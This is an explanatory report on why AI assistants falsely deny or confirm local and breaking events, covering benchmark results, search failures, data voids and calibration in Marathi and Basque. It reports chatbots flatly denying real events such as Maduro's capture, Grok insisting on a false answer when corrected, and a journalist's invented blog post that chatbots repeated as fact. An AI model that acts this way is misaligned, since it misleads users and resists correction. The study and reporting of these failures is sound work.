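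Suppose someone asks whether the closure of the local swimming pool was on the agenda of any council or committee meeting this year. The assistant has a list of agenda items, and none of them mentions the pool.

| Source of the list | Right answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The full index of this year's council and committee agendas | No | The index covers every meeting in the question. |
| The top 20 hits from a search of the council's website | Unknown | The 21st hit might mention the pool. |
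| The full index of planning committee agendas | Unknown | The pool may have come up at a different committee. |

This rule is stricter than the formula for weighing silence, under which a good but incomplete search would lower the chance that the pool was on an agenda. A model's "no" for the 20 hits may mean only "probably not", which isn't an option in the benchmark. Still, a model that answers "no" to both versions of a question has either ignored the difference between them or treated it as too small to matter.

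### What the models got wrong

The main part of CROWN-QA has 2,500 pairs about invented student records, grant rules, drug warnings, laws and catalogues. Min and colleagues tested three small models: Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, which anyone can download, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the over-closure rate, the percentage of "unknown" cases in which the model answered "no". The second is the percentage of "no" cases in which it answered "unknown".

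| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| States the rule | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule, plus step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule, plus "unknown" when in doubt | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, plus a check of the first answer | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |

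With the plain prompt, all three models answered "no" too readily. Gemma-4-12B got both halves right in only 23.2% of pairs, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. Some of these errors may come from the prompt, which asked the model to choose between the labels "certified negative" and "unknown" without defining them. Stating the rule made all three models less likely to answer "no" when they should have answered "unknown", but Gemma-4-12B still did so in 44.6% of those cases.

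Models did worst when the wording only implied that a source was incomplete, as "highlights digest", "activity feed" and "update bulletin" do. They treated almost any list as complete. Across the three models and the four main prompts, they correctly answered "unknown" in only 0 to 27.9% of these cases, but correctly answered "no" in 82.4 to 100% of cases when the wording implied that the source was complete.

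The models could apply the rule when the text plainly stated whether a list was complete. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 got both halves of every such pair right, and the other two models did so in at least 94% of pairs. When the wording only implied that a list was partial, Haiku got both halves right in 15.1% of pairs. Another prompt made the models describe what the question and the evidence each covered before deciding. In between 45% and 72% of their wrong answers, the first mistake was in the description of the evidence.

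This is a serious weakness for local questions, because most sources about a town, such as newspaper websites, what's-on pages and council news feeds, are incomplete and not labelled as such. The council's agenda index is a rare exception, but even that may omit an urgent item that a councillor raised at the meeting.

Telling models to answer "unknown" when in doubt reduced false denials but added needless "unknowns". Qwen3.5-9B's false denials fell by about half, but its needless "unknowns" more than doubled, and it got slightly fewer pairs right. Gemma-4-12B improved overall, but it still answered "no" in every case where the wording only implied that the list was partial. Having Qwen3.5-9B check its first answer raised its score on those cases to 57.7%, the highest for any model and prompt. But it then recognised only 53.8% of the matching complete lists, so it had mostly become more reluctant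 to answer "no" in general.

Min and colleagues found a similar pattern in real conference proceedings. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Haiku correctly answered "unknown" in 98.1% of cases when it had the full list for one of the two collections in the question, but in only 27.8% when it had partial lists for both. With the rule but no instruction to reason, Qwen3.5-9B made the opposite mistake and answered "unknown" every time, even when it had both full lists.

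CROWN-QA contains nothing about local news, and the large models behind most assistants may do better than these three. The models were also told to use only the evidence provided, so CROWN-QA can't show whether an assistant asked about a village would do better by drawing on what it has learned about small newspapers and parish websites.

### Labelling what a source covers

The models did much better when the text spelled out a source's coverage, so a developer could have the search software include that information. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for designing business software that acts through language models, requires the software to record whether it found each piece of evidence it needs, completed the search without a match, failed to complete the search, or found something out of date. If the council's website is down, an assistant built this way would report a failed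 search instead of concluding that there was no notice about the pool.

The method leaves the designer to judge whether a source covers enough to justify answering "no" when a search works but finds no match. Someone can settle this once for a council's agenda index, but perhaps nobody knows what a village newspaper leaves out. Even when sources are labelled correctly, an assistant may search too few of them, so *GroundEval* (2026) tests whether a model checked the expected sources before answering "no".

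A simpler safeguard is to forbid the model from treating silence as a denial. Saeed and Razniewski gave this rule, with three worked examples, to the model that checked their encyclopedia claims. They warn that without it, a model tends to confuse evidence that doesn't mention a claim with evidence that contradicts it. The rule suits Wikipedia, which leaves out most of what happens, but it would produce a needless "unknown" if applied to the council's complete agenda index.

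### Chatbots that denied real events

Assistants in public use have also denied real events, including some that were leading the news. On 11 September 2025, the day after Charlie Kirk died, the chatbot Perplexity wrote on X that he was "still alive", NewsGuard reported. Grok dismissed a video of the shooting as satire with added effects. According to Futurism, when a user objected that Kirk had a bullet wound in the neck, Grok still said the video showed "not a real event", and only later began to correct itself.

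In November 2025 Grok told several users that Mark Carney, who had held the office since March, "has never been Prime Minister" of Canada. When users objected, Grok replied, "My previous response is accurate", and it backed down only after several more prompts, according to rdnewsNOW's *X’s AI chatbot claims Carney isn’t PM, Russian video set in Toronto* (2025). By then there were eight months of online reports about Carney's government, so a thin record can't explain the error.

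American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026. Within hours, Wired asked several chatbots about it. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity replied that the premise of the question was "not supported by credible reporting or official records", and that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models whom Wired had consulted, writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot got it right.

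Two later tests of ChatGPT gave different results. On 5 January the Tow Center, the Columbia University research group behind the CJR article, repeated Wired's question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), published the same day, reports that ChatGPT called the news speculative and, in reply to a later question, called the event fictitious. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture in the same test.

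Marcus found that ChatGPT no longer made the error a couple of hours after Wired's test, and inferred that OpenAI had patched that one answer. The Tow Center instead blames the automatic process that decides, question by question, whether to search the web. Republic World's results fit the Tow Center's explanation better, because a patch should still have been working two days later. The companies don't disclose how this process works, so neither explanation is certain.

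These cases show that a chatbot with access to the web can flatly deny a real, widely reported event and tell a correctly informed user that the news is misinformation. They don't show how often this happens, because journalists report the striking failures and the tests after Maduro's capture put only a few questions to each chatbot. They also don't show whether chatbots deny local events more often than national ones. A search is less likely to find a report of a village event, which makes a false denial more likely. But a model has usually read much less text that contradicts such an event, which makes a false denial less likely, and the models in PhantomBench often confirmed strikes and festivals that had never taken place.

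### How missing information becomes a denial

The version of ChatGPT that Wired tested had a training cutoff in September 2024. Its training text must have described Maduro as president many times and could not have mentioned a raid in 2026. If such a model answers without searching, the most likely continuation of that text is a denial. The model could instead have called the news surprising and explained that its information stopped in 2024. A road accident or a council vote is much less surprising than the capture of a president, so a model has even less reason to deny one that happens after its cutoff.

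A cutoff doesn't explain every such error. In Republic World's test, ChatGPT also said that Donald Trump was not the sitting president, even though he had returned to office in January 2025 and the outlet gives ChatGPT's cutoff as the end of August 2025. Perhaps several years of older text outweighed a few months of newer text. The same may have happened with Grok and Carney. A model could make a similar mistake about a village hall renamed last spring, since most of its training text about the hall would use the old name.

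Models can also give wrong answers about what their training text contains. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied any knowledge of events from November 2023 onward. When the researchers added a hint about its cutoff to its instructions, it produced information about the meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023, which had become public only a week beforehand. A reply such as "I have no record of that" is therefore weak evidence even about what was in the model's training text.

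A model that searches the web may still deny a recent event. A search engine can return only pages its software has already visited and stored, so in the first minutes or hours after a crash, the results may all predate it. By CROWN-QA's rule, evidence that is complete up to yesterday can't justify "no" to a question about this morning. A model that ignores the dates of its results can easily answer "no" anyway.

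Such delays were common in July 2024, when reporters tested chatbots for The Washington Post's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* (2024). Five hours after the shooting at Trump's rally in Pennsylvania, ChatGPT said there had been no assassination attempt, though it had the right answer by the next day. OpenAI explained that ChatGPT was not a real-time product and that the time it took to update varied. Perplexity also denied at first that anyone had shot Trump, but the same reply contained accurate details of the incident and links to sources. A slow index doesn't fully explain this error, because Perplexity had found at least some relevant pages.

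The wording of a question may also make a thorough search less likely. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the Maduro question as "likely fraud". CJR explains that this led the system to use less computing power on the answer. A system that works this way puts the least effort into checking the most surprising news. It might also put little effort into checking a user's report of an explosion in a quiet village.

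Chatbots also decline to answer questions less often than they used to. *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, an Agence France-Presse report in The Star, cites a NewsGuard audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news nearly twice as often as a year earlier. NewsGuard said a key reason was their growing tendency to answer every question. The audit measured false confirmations, but a chatbot that always gives a verdict will also sometimes answer "no" when it should say it doesn't know.

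### Why a small event gets no correction

Within a day of Maduro's capture, any competent search would have found hundreds of reports. Corrections like this depend on someone publishing the right answer, but one article can be enough. From February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models neutral questions about claims it was investigating, once just before publishing each fact check and again afterwards. Every chatbot that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window changed its answer after the fact check appeared. In other cases, chatbots cited the fact check when they corrected themselves.

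Six of the 39 major errors that Full Fact recorded in five months came after the relevant article had been published. Five repeated an earlier mistake. The sixth was a new one, in which Grok corrected what it had said about a remark by Zohran Mamdani but then claimed that he was not the mayor of New York. OpenAI and Google objected that the developer channels Full Fact used don't represent what most people see. Google added that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, Gemini consistently debunked them. The objection casts doubt on how many errors ordinary users would see, but less on the finding that publishing an article often changes the answer.

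There will probably be no article about last week's harvest supper. No fact-checker will investigate whether sixty people ate in a parish hall, and no journalist will ask OpenAI to comment if its model denies that they did. The training data for next year's models will include many accounts of Maduro's capture but may include none of the supper.

Other people are also unlikely to notice the mistake. Grok's denials about Kirk and Carney appeared in public on X, where thousands of users could see and dispute them. Someone who asks about the supper in a private chat may be the only person to read the reply. If she was there, she can correct the assistant, but that doesn't create a page that its next search could find. If she was only checking a neighbour's story, she may go on believing that the neighbour made it up.

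## Whether web search supplies what the model lacks

A web search could correct an assistant that wrongly denies that a harvest supper took place last week, but only if somebody has put a page about the supper online and the assistant finds it, recognises it as relevant and reads it correctly. In a large test on local questions, search improved one model's answers and made another's worse.

### Search on questions about American counties

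LocalBench, which Gao and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, has 14,782 questions about 526 counties in 49 American states. The census and other official statistics supplied 6,120 of the questions, local news 4,662, and local Reddit forums 4,000. An OpenAI model wrote the news and forum questions from the original documents, and a second model filtered out poor ones. The first model's instructions included sample questions, such as which consulting firm won a contract in June 2025 to evaluate the zoning in Athens. Only a few web pages are likely to answer a question like that.

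Gao and colleagues tested 13 model configurations, two of which could search the web. Numerical answers counted as right if they were within 2% of the true figure. Another model graded the other answers, and its grades matched people's in 96% of a sample of 200.

| Model | Right, non-numerical | Answer rate | Right, numerical | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 100% | 6.2% | 100% |
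| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6% | 92.9% | 15.5% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 100% | 12.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8% | 91.7% | 12.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | 100% | 7.5% | 100% |

The paper's summary gives Gemini's gain from search as 13.6 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 4.3. The 13.6 points are exactly the difference between Pro's score with search and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash's score without it, so the paper probably compared two different models. The reported gain of 5.3 points on numerical questions seems to have the same cause, since search didn't change Pro's score on those.

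Accuracy alone understates how much search helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the model also began declining to answer some questions. If the accuracy figures count unanswered questions as failures, its wrong answers fell from 47.5% of the non-numerical questions to about 35%. With one point added for each correct answer and one deducted for each wrong answer, its score per hundred questions would rise from 5 to about 22. GPT-4.1's score would fall from −6 to about −22, because with search it declined to answer more often and still gave more wrong answers.

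With search, both models' stated confidence became a slightly better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and correctness rose from −0.09 to 0.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.29 to 0.37 for GPT-4.1. Even the higher correlations are weak, so a model's stated confidence would give a user little help in deciding which answers to trust.

GPT-4.1's fall of 11.4 points means that on at least 11 questions in every hundred, it answered correctly without search but not with it. Gao and colleagues suspect that the model was worse at telling good local sources from bad ones. They also note that search engines rarely cover county newsletters and neighbourhood forums fully. We can't tell from the scores which problem mattered more, because a model may give the same wrong answer whether it finds no useful page or misreads a good one.

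These models date from 2025, and the assistants people use at the end of 2026 are much stronger. Even with stronger models, LocalBench can't show whether search helps an assistant reject an invented event, because every question has an answer in some document and none concerns such an event.

### Where a search can fail

Suppose the council voted to close the swimming pool, and someone asks an assistant whether it did. The assistant can search the web and still miss the vote for several reasons, each with a different remedy.

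| What goes wrong | How it might happen | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No page exists. | The council never put the minutes online. | Asking the council clerk |
| The search engine hasn't stored the page. | The council posted the minutes an hour ago. | Looking on the council's own site |
| The query misses the page. | The minutes call the pool "the leisure centre". | Searching again with other names |
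| The search returns a page about another place or year. | A town with the same name closed its pool in 2023. | Checking the place and date on the page |
| The model misjudges the right page. | It takes the vote to close the pool for a vote to consult residents. | Comparing the answer with the exact sentence |

The first failure lowers r in the formula for weighing silence, which is the chance that the event left a report. The others lower s, the chance that the search finds a report if one exists. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the search engine has stored the page, a 70% chance that the query then finds it, and a 90% chance that the model then recognises it. Together, these give an s of about 0.5. For the fatal explosion a week ago, with a 70% prior and an r of 0.95, an empty search would then lower the estimate only to 55%. A perfect search that came back empty would lower it to 10%,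 so an empty result can be much weaker evidence against an event even when each step of the search usually works.

Full Fact's trial, which found 39 major errors in five months, included several mistakes about place or year. Three Gemini models and ChatGPT said that a video of the September 2025 Unite the Kingdom march showed the May 2026 march. Grok and two Gemini models mistook a video of a gas explosion in Russia for one of a large fire in Belfast. Grok also mistook a Gujarati community event in Blackburn for a city council meeting. Marches and council meetings recur and look much alike, so a model that matches only the general description can easily choose the wrong one.

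Other errors in the trial concerned what councils had published. A chatbot treated a fake council poster as official, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly claimed that City of York Council had issued statements calling recent displays of flags distressing. Grok misread a real lease notice from Manchester City Council and presented it as evidence about an unrelated project.

OpenAI objected that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves, which it considered important for interpreting the results. A chatbot that couldn't open a link may have guessed what the video showed, which would be more a failure to abstain than a failure of search. Full Fact also didn't publish how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors.

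### How often each step fails

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims from the document collection to the verdict. The claims came from FEVER, AVeriTeC and FEVER 2.0, a later set with claims written to trick fact-checking software. A small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion weights, judged each claim twice. The first time, the software searched tiny collections that contained only the evidence human annotators had picked out. The second time, it searched 5.4 million Wikipedia pages to check the FEVER claims and archives totalling 72,768 web documents to check the AVeriTeC claims.

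Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. The annotators had identified evidence for 228 of the claims, so when a verdict was wrong, the researchers could see where that evidence had been lost.

| What happened before the wrong verdict | Tiny collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the evidence was not in the collection. | 0 | 37 |
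| The search missed evidence that was in the collection. | 0 | 28 |
| The software found the evidence but didn't pass all of it to the model. | 2 | 3 |
| The model received all the evidence. | 56 | 20 |
| The software failed. | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

With the tiny collections, nearly all the errors came after the evidence had reached the model, so a better search engine would have corrected almost none of them. With the full collections, the evidence was missing or wasn't found in 65 of the 90 errors. The two columns aren't strictly comparable. For AVeriTeC in the full collections, the researchers could check only whether the software had reached the web pages the annotators cited, and a different page might have been enough to settle the claim.

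Even when the model had all the evidence, the system often answered "not enough information" about claims that the evidence settled. Of 33 such cases in the tiny collections, the model itself abstained in 15, and automatic checks overruled its verdict in the other 18. One of the overruled verdicts concerned the claim that officials had declared the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, by 11 March 2020. The model correctly rejected the claim because, according to one passage, the county had no confirmed cases on that date. But the word "declared" triggered a check meant for quotations, which changed the verdict to "not enough information".

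A user would see only the final abstention and might conclude that no record existed. Developers who add such checks to an assistant should also record the model's verdict before the checks run, as Pavlíček and colleagues recommend. Otherwise they may try to improve the search when the fault is in the checks' list of verbs.

### Pages on the subject that don't settle the question

A search about a village supper usually returns something, perhaps the village's Wikipedia article, a property website and an account of a supper in the next parish. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied what models do with such material. They call retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible, definite answer to the question, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

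Text can be sufficient under this definition even if it is false. One travel agency's poster would be sufficient for a question about the date of the Jurilovca festival, even though there was no festival. Three posters with different dates would be insufficient, because they don't show which date is right. A developer can apply the definition without knowing the true answer, which makes it useful in a working assistant. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, matched human judgements of sufficiency in 93% of 115 difficult cases.

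Retrieved text made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. The share fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this drop is desirable, since the documents often contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of text raises a model's confidence.

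In LocalBench, the answer rate fell instead, from 100% to a little over 90%. The models had answered every question without search, so the rate could not have risen. In both studies, many of the answers the models gave after searching were wrong.

Pavlíček and colleagues found a stronger version of this effect. The correct verdict for 65 of their Wikipedia claims was "not enough information." The system gave that verdict for 49 of them when it searched the tiny collections, which contained nothing on the subject for 39 of the claims. When it could search all of Wikipedia, it did so for only 14, and in 48 of the 51 errors it declared the claim true or false. The researchers didn't check whether Wikipedia supported any of those verdicts, so some may be correct and the annotators may have missed the evidence. The most likely explanation, though, is that the model abstains when it has nothing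 to read but tends to call a claim true or false once it has a page on the right subject, even if the page doesn't settle the claim.

More elaborate systems have had the same trouble. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the second AVeriTeC shared task, a competition between fact-checking systems, scored above 0.1 on claims with too little evidence or on claims with conflicting evidence. Most claims about village events would belong in one of those two groups, so a system's overall score on such a test is a poor guide to how it would handle them.

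A developer could make an assistant abstain whenever the text is insufficient, but this would discard some correct answers. The strongest models that Joren and colleagues tested were right on 35–62% of questions with insufficient text. Often they had learned the answer in training or could fill in the one missing fact. Sometimes they guessed correctly, which is easy when a question has only two possible answers.

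Joren and colleagues combined a judgement of whether the retrieved text was enough to answer the question with the model's own confidence, and had the model abstain when the combined score was low. For some models and question sets, the share of right answers among the questions the models still answered was 2–10% higher than with confidence alone. On one difficult set, it made no difference to the weakest model.

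### Searching more and searching better sources

When a search for a fatal explosion finds nothing, the obvious next step is to search again. Pavlíček and colleagues tried several ways for the model to do this. In one, the model decided after each search whether it needed another. In a second, it first listed questions and then searched for each. In the most flexible, it worked as an agent that chose its own searches and which passages to open.

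With the full collections, the agent called the model 8 to 11 times per claim, compared with about once for a single search, but ended up with the complete evidence for fewer claims. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it was 1.5 percentage points less accurate than a single search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It stopped 71 of its 293 original investigations because it had tried the same thing twice. Letting the model decide whether to search again did slightly better in one run, but recovered only a few points of the accuracy lost with the larger collections.

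A 9-billion-parameter model is a poor stand-in for a leading assistant, which may be far better at thinking of new queries. Still, the result suggests that the number of searches is a bad measure of how thorough an assistant has been. Repeating a search for "Mill Bridge closed" ten times adds little, while one visit to the county's roadworks page could show whether the bridge is closed.

The choice of source made a very large difference in a test of political fact-checking. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already judged. They scored the models by macro F1, which weights PolitiFact's six verdicts equally and has a maximum of 1. Standard models without search scored about 0.1 to 0.3.

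Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and that of its smaller version by 0.35, but the Gemini models did worse with search. The GPT models linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in nearly half of their answers, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link of any kind in only 14 of more than 6,000 answers. In LocalBench, by contrast, search helped Gemini and harmed GPT-4.1. The two studies used different versions of the models and different kinds of questions. A well-known website had an article with the verdict for every PolitiFact claim, whereas the answer to a LocalBench question might be in a single 2021 story from a small newspaper. An assistant's success at checking national claims is therefore weak evidence that it can check local ones.

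DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models short summaries of PolitiFact articles, chosen automatically for their similarity to the claim. Scores rose by 233% on average. The summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, and when a model received six summaries, the right one was among them 98% of the time, so the model mostly had to match the claim to a summary and copy the verdict. The experiment shows that models can use a good source when they have it, but not that they can reach a sound verdict from raw evidence.

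Nobody publishes fact-checks of claims about parish suppers, but some towns have sources that could be used to check such claims. A council could give assistants direct access to its events calendar, its road closures and the complete index of its agendas. Assistants would then not have to depend on whether a search engine had indexed the right page.

### Voting questions in 2026

Questions about voting show how assistants perform when a good local source certainly exists. Registration deadlines and candidate lists differ from place to place, but election offices publish them, so wrong answers can't be explained by too little online information. The American midterm elections of November 2026 also prompted several tests of newer chatbots.

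One of these was a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes a report by the American broadcaster NPR. 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. Results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

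*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Washington Post review of 3,000 voter guides that the newspaper had asked chatbots to write. ChatGPT's guide for a voter in Missouri included a Senate seat that wasn't up for election, and a guide for Wyoming presented candidates for municipal office as candidates for federal office. The false information usually came from AI-generated websites.

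Wilkins's article also refers to "a nearly 48-percent error rate", but that figure is how often the chatbots failed to name any congressional district when given an exact address. When they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. Out of a hundred addresses, they gave about 41 right answers, 11 wrong ones and 48 with no district. Failing to name a district is unhelpful, but it does less harm than sending someone to research the wrong candidates.

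Other studies found quite different error rates. CyberScoop reported that in the States United Democracy Center's tests in six states in autumn 2025, 6.9% of responses from Google's AI and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained factual errors. Some responses listed the wrong candidates or misdescribed polling sites. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* reported a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections had at least one error. The studies used different questions and may have counted errors differently, so these figures don't show that chatbots became less accurate.

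States United's *AI and Elections* also found that Google's AI and ChatGPT connected voters with authoritative election information less than half the time, a measure closer to the third view of the right answer. A voter who received a wrong deadline but also a link to the state's election office could still have found the right one. An assistant that confirms a local event from a travel agency's website, without mentioning the town hall, gives the user no similar way to correct a mistake.

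### Data voids

The AI-generated websites behind the faulty voter guides had to compete with official ones, but for many local events there are no competing sites. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for searches that turn up few or no results. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) also applies the term to searches whose available pages are deeply problematic, and explains that a search engine with little good material is more likely to return bad material.

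One example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with about 500 people. Google and Bing both showed counts of tens of thousands of results for its name, but most of the first page came from weather, property and directory services that automatically produce a page for every town in the country. Hardly anyone searched Bing for the name in February 2018. With so few pages and searches, someone could fairly easily get a new website onto the first page of results. That was usually enough to reach people, since fewer than 3% of Bing searches led to the second page.

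A void can also open suddenly. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, before a gunman attacked its Baptist church in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit posted false claims linking the gunman to Antifa, the left-wing movement, knowing that search engines had little else to show. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search results cut off the end, so it read as though Antifa had been responsible. Later articles denied the claim, but in doing so they again mentioned the gunman and Antifa together.

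Golebiewski and boyd wrote about people who read search results for themselves. Someone who sees a page of weather forecasts and property listings can tell that the search found little. An assistant that turns one of those results into a confident paragraph removes that clue, unless it says how little it found.

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily a single page could shape AI answers on a topic with little other coverage. In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes writing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for a personal website with little traffic. The article claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was very popular among technology journalists and cited results from a recent contest in South Dakota. Germain had made this up. According to the OECD's *ChatGPT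 and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog*, ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results soon repeated it as fact.

The trick took about 20 minutes. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that it was easy partly because Google's record of searches for the topic was a flat line, so no other page was competing to answer the question. The South Dakota contest was also, in effect, an invented local event, and the chatbots had one source for it. To stop them, a rule requiring a source before confirming an event would also have had to require that the source be independent. A reply that named the source would have worked too: "The only account I found is on the website of one of the journalists it praises."

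Germain's joke was harmless, but the same method would work for inventing an arrest or a festival with tickets for sale. If anyone can create a report of an invented event in 20 minutes, a single page is weak evidence that the event happened, especially if its author gains from the claim.

Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages is not a lasting solution, because new ones can take their place as long as nothing better exists. Somebody has to publish good information where people are likely to search for it. For a small town this may be fairly easy, because an accurate page can fill a void as quickly as a false one. A dated notice on the commune's website saying "There will be no festival in 2026" would have given every assistant that searched for the Jurilovca festival evidence to weigh against the posters.

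## What changes outside English and well-documented regions

A notice on Jurilovca's website would probably be in Romanian, while a visitor from Hamburg might ask ChatGPT about the festival in German. The assistant could go wrong because it handles one of these languages badly, or because hardly anyone has written about the 2026 festival in any language. Better translation helps only with the first problem.

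### Confidence about local news in Marathi

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tried to separate these causes using Marathi, the main language of the Indian state of Maharashtra. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered three sets of factual questions without searching the web:

- 750 general trivia questions in English
- the same 750 questions in Marathi, which Google Translate produced and native speakers spot-checked
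- 201 questions in Marathi about local events, which three native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports that predated the models' training cutoffs

One of the local questions asks in which part of the city of Nashik a tribunal halted tree felling in 2022.

Each model first saw only the question and stated how likely it was to answer correctly. After answering, it saw the question and its answer together and stated how likely the answer was to be right. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for both estimates.

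| Questions | GPT-5.4, before answering | GPT-5.4, after | Claude, before answering | Claude, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia in English | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| The same trivia in Marathi | 0.205 | 0.189 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Local questions in Marathi | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.378 | 0.255 |

Translation hardly changed GPT-5.4's calibration. Claude's calibration got worse, but was still better than GPT-5.4's in English. On the local questions, the average gap between confidence before answering and accuracy was 42 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 38 for Claude.

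GPT-5.4's confidence before answering had an AUROC of 0.567 on the English trivia and 0.521 on the local questions. Claude's had AUROCs of 0.656 and 0.558. Neither model's confidence was much use for predicting which local questions it would get right. But GPT-5.4's confidence was nearly as unhelpful on the English trivia, and its AUROC there has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the drop may be due to chance. The rise in calibration error is much too large to be due to chance.

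On the local questions, confidence estimates made after answering had about a third less calibration error than those made before. On the English trivia there was almost no difference. This matters to developers who use a model's confidence to decide whether it should search the web. A model that judges from the question alone will be least reliable about local events, which need a search most. Drafting an answer first takes more compute but gives a better estimate.

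Even the confidence estimate made after answering would miss many invented answers. Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers by type of error, drawing from the whole study, which also covered mathematics and logic puzzles. Answers with made-up facts had the highest average confidence, 84% before answering and 76% after.

Kale doesn't attribute the gap between the two Marathi sets to locality alone, because the sets also differ in other ways. Native speakers wrote the local questions in Marathi, while software translated the trivia. People graded the local answers and could give partial credit, whereas the trivia answers had to match a reference answer in English or Marathi. The local questions may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to Maharashtra, since a question about a tree-felling order in Ohio might be just as difficult. Because the models never saw the local questions in English,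 the study can't show how much the Marathi wording contributed.

### What local text adds to a model

*BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) had already made that comparison for Basque, a language of northern Spain and south-western France, but it measured accuracy rather than confidence. It tested models on 4,756 multiple-choice questions in both Basque and English. Some questions were about the Basque Country, such as where a champion of the local ball game was born, and others were of general interest. Each question had three options, so random guessing would score 33%.

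| Model | Local questions in English | Local questions in Basque | General questions in English | General questions in Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.2% | 69.5% | 91.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.9% | 71.3% | 91.9% | 90.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.2% | 37.4% | 77.7% | 54.2% |
| Llama 2 70B with further training on Basque text | 62.6% | 64.9% | 73.6% | 72.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by less than 3 points when the questions were in Basque instead of English, but by about 20 when they covered local instead of general topics. For the strongest models of the time, scarce knowledge was therefore a much bigger problem than the language of the question, which is consistent with Kale's results. Llama 2 70B handled Basque poorly, and its score on general questions fell by 23 points in that language.

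The last row of the table shows Llama 2 after developers continued training it on Basque text, most of it news. Its accuracy on local questions in English rose by 13.5 points, so it could use in English much of what it had learned in Basque. It still did slightly better on local questions in Basque, so the transfer was incomplete. The training also lowered its accuracy on general questions in English by 4 points, and by 11 points for the smallest version of Llama 2.

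Translating Basque questions into English before answering them raised the original Llama 2 70B's score by 5 points on local questions and 17 on general ones. It lowered the score of the version with Basque training by 19 points on local questions and 7 on general ones. Perhaps the translation software garbled local names that the model would have recognised in Basque. A developer who tests translation only on general questions could easily miss the damage it does to answers on local ones.

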